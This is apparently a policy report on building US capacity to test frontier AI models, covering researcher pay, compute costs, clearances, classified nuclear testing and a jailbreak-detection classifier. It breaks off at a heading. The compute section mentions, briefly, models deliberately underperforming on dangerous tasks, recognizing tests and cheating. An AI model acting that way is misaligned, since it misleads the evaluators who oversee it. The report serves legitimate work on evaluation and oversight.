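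By May the program had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding procedures. The head of FedRAMP, the cloud security program, said that veterans' preference, which gives former service members an advantage in federal hiring, had made recruitment difficult. The program's structure was also a problem, because the personnel office finds the candidates but each agency has to hire them, pay them and give them work. Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* had warned that this division of work could cause delays, and suggested that Congress give agencies money specifically for the recruits.

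These results are better than they looked in the spring. Hundreds of engineers were willing to work for federal salaries, and most of the delay came after the government had found them. However, the program recruits mainly young software and data engineers, so its success doesn't show that CAISI could hire someone who has spent five years training frontier models.

With two-year appointments, an office also loses people soon after they learn the job. A House bill from November would give Tech Force members a faster route to permanent posts (Newhouse, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, prefers hiring experts for temporary "tours of duty". He says that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in industry (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources,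 OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). Tours of duty make sense for people who would accept a large pay cut for two years but not for a career. CAISI would still need some permanent staff to maintain its tests and remember why earlier ones failed.

### How a contractor sets pay

An FFRDC's operator uses its own salary scale, but the sponsor influences pay because it covers the cost. Federal contracting rules allow the operator to charge only for "reasonable" compensation, which officials judge partly by what similar employers pay. The Energy Department also reviews its laboratories' plans for annual raises and approves the pay of key managers.

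The government also limits how much of any one employee's pay a contractor can charge to it. The cap covers salary, bonuses and some pension contributions. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) sets it at $671,000 for 2025, up from $646,000 in 2024. The cap rises each year with a national index of employment costs. According to Aprio, an accounting firm, it rose 3.87% for 2025, and another increase of that size would bring it to about $697,000 in 2026.

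The contractor ceiling is more than three times the main federal cap, and it's more flexible. An operator may pay someone more than the ceiling if it covers the difference from other income. Crowell & Moring's *Compensation Caps Rule Finalized* (2016) notes that agencies can also make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists.

In practice, researchers at the national laboratories earn far less than $671,000. Lawrence Livermore's job postings in 2025 offered AI and machine-learning researchers roughly $150,000 to $225,000. That is more than NIST would usually pay the same person, but the ranges overlap a great deal. A laboratory with thousands of scientists can't easily pay its AI group three times as much as its physicists. A new center that employed only AI specialists would have more freedom to raise salaries, provided its sponsor accepted AI companies as the relevant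 "similar employers". Commerce should decide whether to accept them before choosing an operator, because the case for the center partly depends on the answer.

### What AI companies pay

The FAS memo gives no source or calculation for its two multiples. Twice the $197,200 cap is $394,400, and five times the cap is $986,000.

The figure for new PhDs is plausible. Anthropic's 2025 postings for research scientists included salaries of $315,000 to $560,000, and OpenAI advertised research jobs at about $295,000 to $440,000. Neither range includes company shares, which make up much of the pay at these firms. A new PhD at the bottom of Anthropic's range would need about $79,000 a year in shares to reach twice the federal cap.

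For senior researchers, the memo may be too cautious. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That stock alone is worth more than seven times the federal pay cap. A few very large awards probably raise the average, so a typical employee may receive much less. In an extreme case, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, which no government-funded center will compete with.

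Both multiples apply to a small group of rich companies. Many AI researchers work for smaller firms, universities or nonprofits that pay far less, and a center could recruit from those. Equity is also worth less than its stated value to someone who may leave before receiving all of it or who doubts that the share price will last. These are reasons to treat FAS's figures as the upper end of the pay a center must compete with, although the people who know most about frontier models tend to work at the richest companies.

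### Two candidates and their offers

The table compares hypothetical offers to a new machine learning PhD and a senior researcher who are both considering government work. Each receives a generous offer on NIST's normal scale, an offer at Livermore's 2025 rates, and an offer from a new center that has decided to pay much more. The new center offers the PhD an assumed $250,000 and the senior researcher the full 2025 contractor ceiling. The company offers are based on FAS's multiples.

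| Offer | New PhD | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's normal scale | $133,142 | $197,200 |
| NIST's authority for 15 experts | Unlikely to qualify | About $292,000 |
| FFRDC at Livermore's rates | About $150,000 | About $225,000 |
| New FFRDC with high pay | $250,000 | $671,000 |
| Leading AI company, including equity | $394,400 | $986,000 |

At Livermore's rates, the FFRDC closes about 6% of the pay gap between NIST and the company for the new PhD, and about 4% for the senior researcher. Few people who have turned down NIST over money would change their minds for that increase. The high-paying center closes about 45% of the gap for the PhD and 60% for the senior researcher.

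The second result depends on paying every senior researcher the most the government will normally reimburse. Twenty of them would cost $13.4 million a year, more than CAISI's budget. A center with the budget FAS suggests for TACK could afford only a handful of them. Members of Congress might also object to a contractor's employees earning more than twice as much as a cabinet secretary.

NIST's little-known special authority closes about 12% of the pay gap for a senior researcher, three times as much as an FFRDC paying Livermore's rates would. If Congress gave CAISI 50 or 100 posts under this authority and the money to fill them, CAISI could pay at least as much as many existing laboratories.

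### Britain's in-house recruits

UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff while remaining part of a ministry. It got permission to pay them outside the civil service's usual framework for digital and data specialists. Its 2025 postings offered research scientists and engineers total pay of £65,000 to £145,000, combining a normal civil-service salary with a "technical talent allowance". At the top of the range, the allowance was larger than the salary. The £145,000 maximum was just below £150,000, the level at which British rules long required a Treasury minister to approve a public salary.

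At recent exchange rates, £145,000 is about $190,000, slightly less than the American cap. UK AISI has therefore built a much larger technical team than CAISI could afford, and has done so without paying anyone in those jobs more than NIST is already allowed to pay. It has attracted senior people from AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, as well as recent graduates.

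This is the best evidence against the claim that a government needs a contractor to hire AI researchers. The comparison is not quite fair, because salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so a British researcher may give up less by joining the government. But Google DeepMind is also based in London and competes for the same people. The difference in budgets matters more. Paying one hundred people £105,000 each, the middle of UK AISI's range, would cost about £10.5 million a year. An institute with a budget of roughly $80 million could afford that, but one with $10 million could not.

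A headcount doesn't show how long people stay. If most of UK AISI's researchers left for companies after two years, the institute would have to keep training replacements, and raising pay might cost less. CAISI has had departures, according to ABC News, but its director changed repeatedly in 2026, so it is hard to know how much pay contributed to them.

### Reasons to accept less money

People join these institutes for reasons other than pay, and an institute inside government can offer most of the same attractions as an FFRDC.

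Access to unreleased models is one of them, since few researchers outside the companies get it. CAISI can offer this access today, but a new center would have to wait until developers agreed to provide it.

FAS puts more weight on the freedom to choose research questions and publish the answers. It says that many leading industry researchers have been seeking university jobs despite much lower salaries, but doesn't say how many. The argument is plausible for research on how to measure models but weaker for testing them, since developers share unreleased models in confidence. Under the House bill, for example, CAISI could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent. An FFRDC that tested the same models would probably have to accept similar terms.

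Still, the freedom to publish could currently give an FFRDC an advantage in hiring. CAISI has reportedly held back its work on leading American models, and a researcher who wants a public record of results may hesitate to join it. A sponsoring agreement could protect the center's right to publish its methods and any results that don't reveal a developer's secrets. If the agreement gave the sponsor a veto over every paper, the center would lose one of its main attractions for researchers.

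A contractor can also hire faster, because it can make an offer after a few interviews without following federal rules on ranking candidates or veterans' preference. Speed matters when a company is offering the same person a job that week. The advantage is smaller for classified work, because a contractor's employees also need security clearances.

FFRDCs have a less clear advantage in job security. The federal government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, which may put people off joining it, but MITRE's layoffs that year show that contractors' jobs aren't safe either.

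### The staff a center would help to recruit

A center's hiring advantage would probably be greatest among experienced engineers and researchers who want to work on safety but won't accept a federal salary. These people build the test environments, run the experiments and notice when a model is cheating. Many could earn $400,000 or more at a leading company. A center that offered $250,000 to $350,000 might persuade a fair number of them to take less money to do this work. NIST's normal pay scale is far below that range.

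The center would help less with hiring specialists in biology, chemistry and conventional cybersecurity, whom CAISI needs to write questions and judge a model's answers. Most of them don't have offers from AI companies, and federal salaries are closer to what they earn elsewhere. CAISI can also hire some of them by the day or borrow them from universities. The Tech Force shows that many young engineers will accept federal pay, but the few new PhDs with offers from leading companies would give up more than a third of their income even at a fairly generous FFRDC.

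Neither kind of institution can compete on pay for the most sought-after researchers. Both can hope to attract people who already have enough money, or who think the work is important enough to give up most of their pay for a while. Those who made their money at an AI company may still own its shares, which creates a conflict of interest at either kind of institution.

Before paying for a new institution, Congress could test how much the cap matters. It could raise CAISI's budget to the $100 million that Obernolte suggests, remove the limit of 15 on its highly paid experts, and see who applies. FAS recommends something similar in its plan for CAISI+, which would use direct hiring, senior scientific pay and retention bonuses. If good candidates still turned CAISI down over pay, the case for an FFRDC would be much stronger. But the test would take a year or two, and it would delay any center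 that Congress approved afterward by the same amount of time.

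## Computing power: national laboratory machines and commercial clusters

Computing power is a weaker argument for a contractor-run center than pay is. Most tests of frontier models run either on the developer's own computers or on a few hundred chips, which CAISI could rent if it had the money. The national laboratories' much larger machines would help with some work, but CAISI doesn't own them, and a new center at the Commerce Department wouldn't either.

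### What each kind of test needs

AI models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. Testers need almost none of their own to question a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. They send questions over the internet, the developer's chips produce the answers, and an ordinary computer can record and grade them.

Agents need far more computing because they may work on one task for hours, writing plans and code and rereading what they have done. If the model is closed, the developer's chips still do this work, called inference. The tester supplies the simulated environment, such as CAISI's imitation of Google's office software, and this environment runs on ordinary processors.

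Testers need GPUs of their own, or rented ones, for three kinds of work:

- Testing open-weight models, which anyone can download. A tester could use the developer's online service instead, but the developer would then see the questions. CAISI would hardly want to send secret test questions to a Chinese company.
- Retraining a model to draw out hidden abilities. A model may refuse a dangerous task, or do it badly on purpose, even though it has the skill. Training it on good examples of similar work can bring the skill out.
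- Studying a model's internals. Researchers record the activity inside the model as it works and look, for instance, for signs that it has recognized a test.

Retraining a closed model or studying its internals also requires the developer to hand over the weights or run the experiment, however much computing power the center has.

### What two experiments might cost

Suppose a team wants to test an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, or weights. The model uses 50 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). The team rents Nvidia H100 GPUs, released in 2022, for $3 an hour each. All the inputs below are illustrative assumptions.

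| | Agent test | Retraining experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | 200 tasks × 10 attempts × 5 conditions = 10,000 runs | 20 retrained versions |
| Tokens | 1 million generated in each run | 1 billion training tokens for each version |
| Speed of each GPU | 250 tokens a second | 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| GPU-hours | 11,111 | 8,333 |
| GPU cost | $33,333 | $25,000 |
| Simulated environments | $11,111 | None |
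| Total | About $44,000 | $25,000 |
| Time on 256 GPUs | 43 hours | 33 hours |

The five conditions in the agent test could be different sets of tools or instructions. Each agent produces 50 tokens a second, so a run lasts more than five and a half hours. The simulated environment for each run costs 20 cents an hour.

Retraining takes about six operations per active parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. One version therefore takes 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and the example assumes the team gets a fifth of that, so one version takes 417 GPU-hours.

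The speed of the agent test is the least certain input. Long documents slow a model down, and at a quarter of the assumed speed the GPU cost would be $133,000. If the team used reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores, ten billion tokens of practice would add $33,000 to the cost of retraining. Failed runs could easily double either bill.

Buying the agent test's 10 billion tokens from a developer at an assumed price of $25 per million would cost $250,000, not including any charge for the text the agents read. The cost of testing a closed model could therefore depend more on whether the developer lets testers use it for free than on how many GPUs the testers have.

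Memory can also determine the size of the cluster. Retraining the whole model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 terabytes for this model, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The team would need more than 200 H100s at once, even though each version takes less than two hours on 256 of them. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far fewer H100s.

Running both experiments every month would cost the team about $830,000 a year, which is consistent with FAS's estimate of millions of dollars a year for a larger program. The same amount would pay for about three engineers at $250,000 each, so a center that recruited dozens of them would spend much more on salaries than on these experiments.

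### The laboratories' machines in late 2026

The Genesis Mission, the White House's AI-for-science program, is adding machines designed for AI to laboratories that have mostly bought computers for simulation. The table lists the new machines alongside the main existing ones, with Britain's Isambard-AI for comparison.

| Machine and location | Main chips | Status | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | Opened in November 2026 | Genesis projects and paying users |
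| Frontier, Oak Ridge | About 37,600 AMD MI250X | In use since 2022 | Researchers who win time |
| Aurora, Argonne | About 63,700 Intel GPU Max | Open to researchers since 2025 | Researchers who win time |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | In use | Nuclear weapons laboratories |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned | Genesis research |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned, no opening date | Genesis research |
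| Mission and Vision, Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Full deployment in 2027 and 2028 | Classified work on Mission, open research on Vision |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Delivery in 2028 | Scientific research |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | Opened in 2025 | British researchers, with priority for UK AISI |

Amir (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, that Lux is the first Genesis supercomputer to open. AMD and the Energy Department are sharing the cost. According to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, their $1 billion deal also covers a second machine.

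The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux, gives half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year to Genesis. (Each node is a server with eight GPUs.) It sells the other half, and AMD uses some of that for its own development and testing. Paid projects can start in any month and last from six months to five years, but a customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six months. That is 1.4 million GPU-hours, about 12 times what the team would use in six months if it ran both experiments monthly. At $3 per GPU-hour, this minimum would cost $4.2 million.

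This would be a poor purchase for CAISI on its present budget, but several agencies might share it. They could use the hours at any scale. Oak Ridge gives the example of running 3,200 GPUs for eighteen days, which would suit an urgent series of tests.

The other new machines are less certain. In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) announced Solstice and Equinox, and ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* put Equinox's delivery in the first half of 2026. But in mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as "in the planning stages". Even Lux was late. Oak Ridge had aimed for early 2026, according to AIP, and later for July, according to GovCIO Media & Research. A testing program planned for 2027 would be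 safer relying on machines that already work.

In July 2026 Argonne also asked companies and universities how they could help build a 100,000-GPU center, the size planned for Solstice. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money within 18 months, according to Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026). Argonne wants to hear from organizations that might sponsor or reserve capacity there, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Commerce could ask now for a small guaranteed share of that capacity for model testing, while Argonne is still negotiating with partners. A share would be harder to get after investors have claimed the capacity.

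### Commercial clusters are much larger

In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research group Epoch AI ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data center it tracks. The site's computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the city of San Diego consumes on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824.

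Computing capacity gives a more direct comparison. Lux is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s in peak speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. New Carlisle had the equivalent of 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued until November 2026, the largest site would have had the capacity of about 1.6 million H100s, or 160 times that of Lux. Even Solstice, at roughly 250,000, would fall short of the June 2025 record. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, calls a 10,000-GPU machine like Equinox "modest".

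Companies need these sites to train models and serve millions of customers, which a testing body does not have to do. The 256 GPUs in the example are about 6% of Lux. Isambard-AI, with 5,448 GPUs, is far larger than UK AISI would need for ordinary tests. In 2023 the British government promised the institute priority on the country's public AI computers, so an office inside a ministry can get such access without owning or running a supercomputer.

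The gap in size matters more when extra computing improves the model's own performance. An agent may fail to solve a problem in ten attempts or an afternoon, but solve it in a thousand attempts or a month. A tester with a small budget could therefore conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability that a wealthy attacker could pay to bring out. If each run in the example used 100 million tokens instead of 1 million, the GPU cost would rise to $3.3 million, and a machine like Lux would start to look useful.

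### Obstacles to using the laboratories' machines

The wait for time on the large open machines is a problem for testing AI models. The Energy Department awards much of the time on Frontier and Aurora through INCITE, an annual competition that has usually taken proposals in spring for projects starting the following January. A developer could release a model and replace it in that time. Laboratory directors can award some smaller amounts of computing time at any point in the year, and a testing body would do better to ask for those.

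The Department of Energy usually expects users who receive free computing time to publish their results. It charges for proprietary work, and confidential tests of an unreleased model would probably count as proprietary unless the department adopted them as part of its mission. The tests would also compete with many scientific projects for computing time. The Genesis Mission produced 297 projects in its first year alone, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

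On most laboratory machines, users then submit a job to a batch queue and wait for software to start it when enough nodes are free. This works well for a simulation that runs from start to finish, but agents need a model that stays available while they use tools and wait for results. Many laboratories also favor very large jobs and cut small ones off after a few hours, while a single run in the example lasts more than five. Lux handles agents better than most of these machines because it supports Kubernetes, software for keeping services running, as well as a batch queue. Argonne's inference service lets researchers query language models much as they would through a commercial service. It would suit simple tests of open-weight models if Argonne offered the right ones.

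The chips may also differ from the developer's. Software written for Nvidia's GPUs often needs changes before it runs well on AMD's or Intel's, and a model may give slightly different answers because the chips round numbers differently. Testers would need to check that a poor score reflects the model and not a faulty conversion. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's as well as Nvidia's, so no single machine will match every developer's. An Nvidia executive overstated the similarity when telling GovCIO Media & Research that Argonne's new systems would use the same technology as "all major AI labs around the world".

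Older laboratory machines are also at a disadvantage because they were designed for simulation. Simulating a climate or a nuclear explosion requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, while AI models can work with 8 bits or fewer. Frontier's chips don't directly support the 8-bit format that many current models use. Lux can do 63 times as many operations a second in that format as in 64-bit arithmetic. The Top500 ranking of supercomputers uses a 64-bit test, so Lux's 14th place is weak evidence of how well it runs language models.

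Finally, the laboratories keep open and classified computers apart. Livermore uses El Capitan for classified weapons work and a smaller companion, Tuolumne, for open science, according to MEA Tech Watch. El Capitan was the world's fastest machine until a Chinese system overtook it in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Testers who move an experiment from the open machine to the classified one may have to install the model and software again, and they can't freely take the results out. A laboratory with two powerful machines may therefore have only one that suits a given test.

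The rules for sharing the Genesis machines were also unfinished in March, when the Department of Energy (2026) said in a presentation that experts were still working out cybersecurity and how to vet users. Lux currently has the same "moderate" security controls as Frontier. A developer may want stronger protection before it lets anyone load unreleased model weights onto it.

### Renting chips or building a small cluster

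Renting a commercial cluster is better for most unclassified work. A team can start within weeks, choose chips that match the developer's, and stop paying when the test ends.

Buying the 256 GPUs for the team in the example would cost $12.8 million, or $3.2 million a year over four years, assuming $50,000 per GPU including servers and networking. Electricity, space and technicians might add $1.8 million a year. Renting 256 GPUs around the clock at $3 an hour each would cost $6.7 million a year. Buying would save money only if the team used the GPUs more than about three-quarters of the time, but the two monthly experiments would use about a tenth of their capacity.

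A secure cluster can still be worth building because a developer may refuse to let testers put unreleased weights in a commercial cloud. The cloud company may also have a stake in the model or in one of its competitors. FAS cites an estimate that a cluster for verifying and evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced GPUs. For comparison, Meta used 16,000 H100 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024.

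The secure facility in the plan for CAISI+ would house such a cluster, disconnected from outside networks. FAS estimates that setting up CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million. Even 512 GPUs at $50,000 each would cost only $25.6 million, so most of the money would have to go to other things, including a building that could keep out foreign intelligence services. FAS doesn't expect construction to begin until the second year.

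Buying chips could also take longer than usual. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that commercial AI data centers are absorbing new hardware and that the November Top500 list had the fewest new systems in 33 years.

### When a laboratory's machines are worth the trouble

A laboratory's computers are most useful for large experiments on models whose weights the testers already have. Testers could retrain a Chinese open-weight model in hundreds of ways, or let thousands of copies attempt the same attack. Lux is especially well suited to this work because each of its GPUs has 288 gigabytes of memory. The 16 terabytes needed to retrain the trillion-parameter model would fit on 56 GPUs, or seven nodes, though a real run would need some spare memory.

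Machines designed for simulation are useful when scientists need to simulate an AI model's output, such as a new material or a change to a weapon's design, to find out whether it would work. Few testing bodies could run these simulations on rented GPUs, and for nuclear weapons they would also need the laboratories' classified software.

A testing body gains little from a supercomputer when it queries a closed model, studies jailbreaks through the developer's ordinary service, or writes new test questions. The developer's chips do most of the computing, and the difficult part is getting access to the right version of the model. Much of CAISI's work is of this kind, which helps explain how it can operate on such a small budget.

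None of this requires a new FFRDC. Commerce's proposed laboratory would have to negotiate for time on Lux or Aurora, as CAISI would, although it might employ more engineers who could use that time well. A testing program run by the Energy Department, as S. 2938 proposes, would have easier access, because the department sets priorities for its own machines and could move an urgent test ahead of other work.

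## Security clearances and classified testing

A new center's researchers might wait about eight months for top secret clearances, and those who aren't US citizens could not get them. CAISI avoids much of this wait by borrowing cleared people and rooms from other agencies, including ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. All ten are FFRDCs, so the government already has contractor-run centers that can help with classified AI tests, and a new one would have to offer something they don't.

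### Why some tests need secrets

Suppose a model generates instructions for building part of a nuclear weapon. A physicist without a clearance could say whether the instructions sound plausible, but perhaps not whether the part would work. The instructions could save a weapon builder years if they are correct, or waste the builder's time if they are wrong. Experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said the need for highly classified information is a key difficulty in assessing nuclear risks. The forum's solution is to study earlier steps, such as the theft of nuclear material. That makes sense for terrorism, but it doesn't show whether a model could help a government that already has the material.

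Secrets matter less in biology and chemistry, where scientists have published much of the dangerous knowledge. Testers can still learn from intelligence reports which methods real groups have tried and where they got stuck. In cybersecurity, testers who know about an unpublished software flaw can check whether a model finds it unaided.

The test questions may also need protection. Ordinary confidentiality is enough to keep developers from training on them. For example, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on exclusive data. Questions need to be classified when they would themselves help an adversary. A list of the steps that American experts consider hardest in building a bomb, for instance, would help someone trying to build one.

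Even a model's answers to test questions may be classified. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. How this applies to a chatbot's output is unsettled, but a careful laboratory would not use an ordinary office computer to ask a model about weapon design.

A classified computer has no connection to the open internet, so testers can't use it to send questions to a developer's servers. The developer can let them install the model on the classified system. This is clearly possible, since Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* describes OpenAI models running on a machine that the laboratory had moved to a classified network. Otherwise, testers can ask unclassified questions on an unclassified computer and bring the answers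 in for cleared experts to grade. This is easier to arrange, but the testers can't use secret information in their follow-up questions.

### Clearances, cleared organizations and secure rooms

A personnel clearance is a decision that the government can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. The Energy Department has its own clearance system for nuclear information, which the law calls Restricted Data.

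| Clearance or access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Secret | Information whose release could seriously damage national security |
| Top secret | Information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage |
| Sensitive compartmented information | Intelligence sources and methods, with separate approval for each compartment |
| L (Energy Department) | Secret information in general, but only the lowest level of Restricted Data |
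| Q (Energy Department) | Restricted Data up to top secret, including weapons design |

To see classified information, a person must have both a clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning that the job requires the information. Even if everyone at a new center had a top secret clearance, its staff could not see the NSA's tests unless the NSA agreed.

A contractor also needs a facility clearance, which covers the whole organization, not just its building. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the contractor for one. Officials then vet its senior managers and check whether foreign owners could influence the work. A bidder without this clearance might be unable to start the process until Commerce selects it, which favors bidders that already do classified work.

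The most sensitive intelligence has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room built to prevent eavesdropping. Staff leave their phones outside. A SCIF for AI testing might also need enough power and cooling for hundreds of GPUs, which few secure offices have.

### What the wait means for an AI team

In late 2024, the agency that conducts most federal background investigations took an average of about eight months to process a top secret clearance and four and a half months for a secret one. Those averages exclude the slowest 10% of cases. The agency has since been reducing its backlog, so the wait may now be shorter. Some people can start secret work earlier with an interim clearance. People with an active top secret clearance can also get a Q clearance faster, because the Energy Department can reuse the investigation.

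Security clearances for AI researchers may take longer than average because investigators look closely at recent drug use and at foreign relatives and contacts, which many people in the field have.

Only US citizens can hold a normal clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access, but not to top secret information, and Restricted Data has stricter rules. A permanent resident who has worked in the country for years is therefore in much the same position as a new arrival. Since 2025, a law has also barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless they are permanent residents or receive a waiver.

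Suppose a new center hires 20 AI researchers, of whom 12 are citizens without clearances and eight are foreign nationals. The 12 citizens apply for top secret clearances on their first day. At the late 2024 pace, most have them after about eight months, but at least one will probably take longer. If two of the 12 fail or leave, half of the original team can do classified work. While they wait, the 12 applicants can do only unclassified work, for a combined eight staff-years. That time isn't wasted if the center has plenty of unclassified testing.

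If the center follows NIST's earlier pace and begins unclassified tests in December 2028, researchers who join that month would be ready for top secret work around August 2029. The operator could shorten the delay by hiring people who already hold clearances, but few of them have trained or attacked frontier models.

The citizenship rule also affects CAISI, in one respect more severely, because federal agencies can rarely hire noncitizens into regular jobs, even for unclassified work. A contractor-run FFRDC can hire them for that work, so it could recruit from a wider pool for most AI testing, though not for classified testing.

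### What the national laboratories already do

The October memorandum on AI from President Biden's White House (2024) divided testing among agencies according to the secrets involved. Unclassified tests went to the institute that is now CAISI, classified cyber tests to the NSA, and tests for nuclear risks to the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA was to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, testing the normal model and, where useful, a version retrained to perform better at dangerous tasks. The Energy Department was also to start a pilot project for classified tests for chemical and biological risks.

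In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced that document. It does not publicly restate the division of labor, although it also provides for a classified annex. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", and it calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had been arguing over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). H.R. 9965 would settle at least the nuclear part of that question in law.

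#### The TRAINS task force

CAISI gets help from the laboratories through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names the ten laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are the nuclear weapons laboratories.

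Members contribute experts and equipment, develop tests together and attack models in joint exercises. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the task force as still active. Evaluators from across government could join CAISI's tests, and they regularly gave feedback through TRAINS. There is no public count of how many CAISI tests used a laboratory's secrets or staff, so it is hard to judge how well the arrangement works.

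#### Detecting dangerous nuclear questions

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is better documented. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of the company's Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than, say, energy or medicine. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

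The two sides had trouble checking the classifier because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

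These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about false alarms in real use. All the errors were missed dangerous prompts, so the percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, only about 80 would be harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 80 right.

Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear topics, of which 100 are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of those, but with a false-alarm rate of 1% it would also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic saw false alarms after it deployed the classifier, when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which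 summarizes flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. Anthropic does not give accuracy figures for real traffic.

The project also shows how an agency can use a few cleared experts efficiently. The experts used their classified knowledge to study the model, then turned some of what they knew into guidance that the company's engineers could use. A testing program organized this way would need fewer AI researchers with Q clearances, although someone with expertise in both AI and the classified subject would still be valuable.

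### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the central role in classified testing, but only for cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" and must consult other officials before designating one. According to the text in the Federal Register, the agencies that write the benchmarks only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

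A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, a company planning to release it to trusted partners on 1 May and the public on 1 June would give the government its 30 days of access from around 1 April. The order rules out any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model, so the company is formally free to refuse.

The order provided no new funding, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations would do the technical work. The service also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of several models could become targets for attackers.

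Officials had until 1 August to write the voluntary framework that puts this into practice. The White House said they met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but it did not publish the result. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not. The administration could therefore have published the framework without declassifying anything.

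Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended White House meetings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. That sounds broader than the order, which refers only to cyber capabilities. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

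The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is a serious gap because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. CAISI can test such a model after its release, but by then attackers may also have it.

#### How it has worked since

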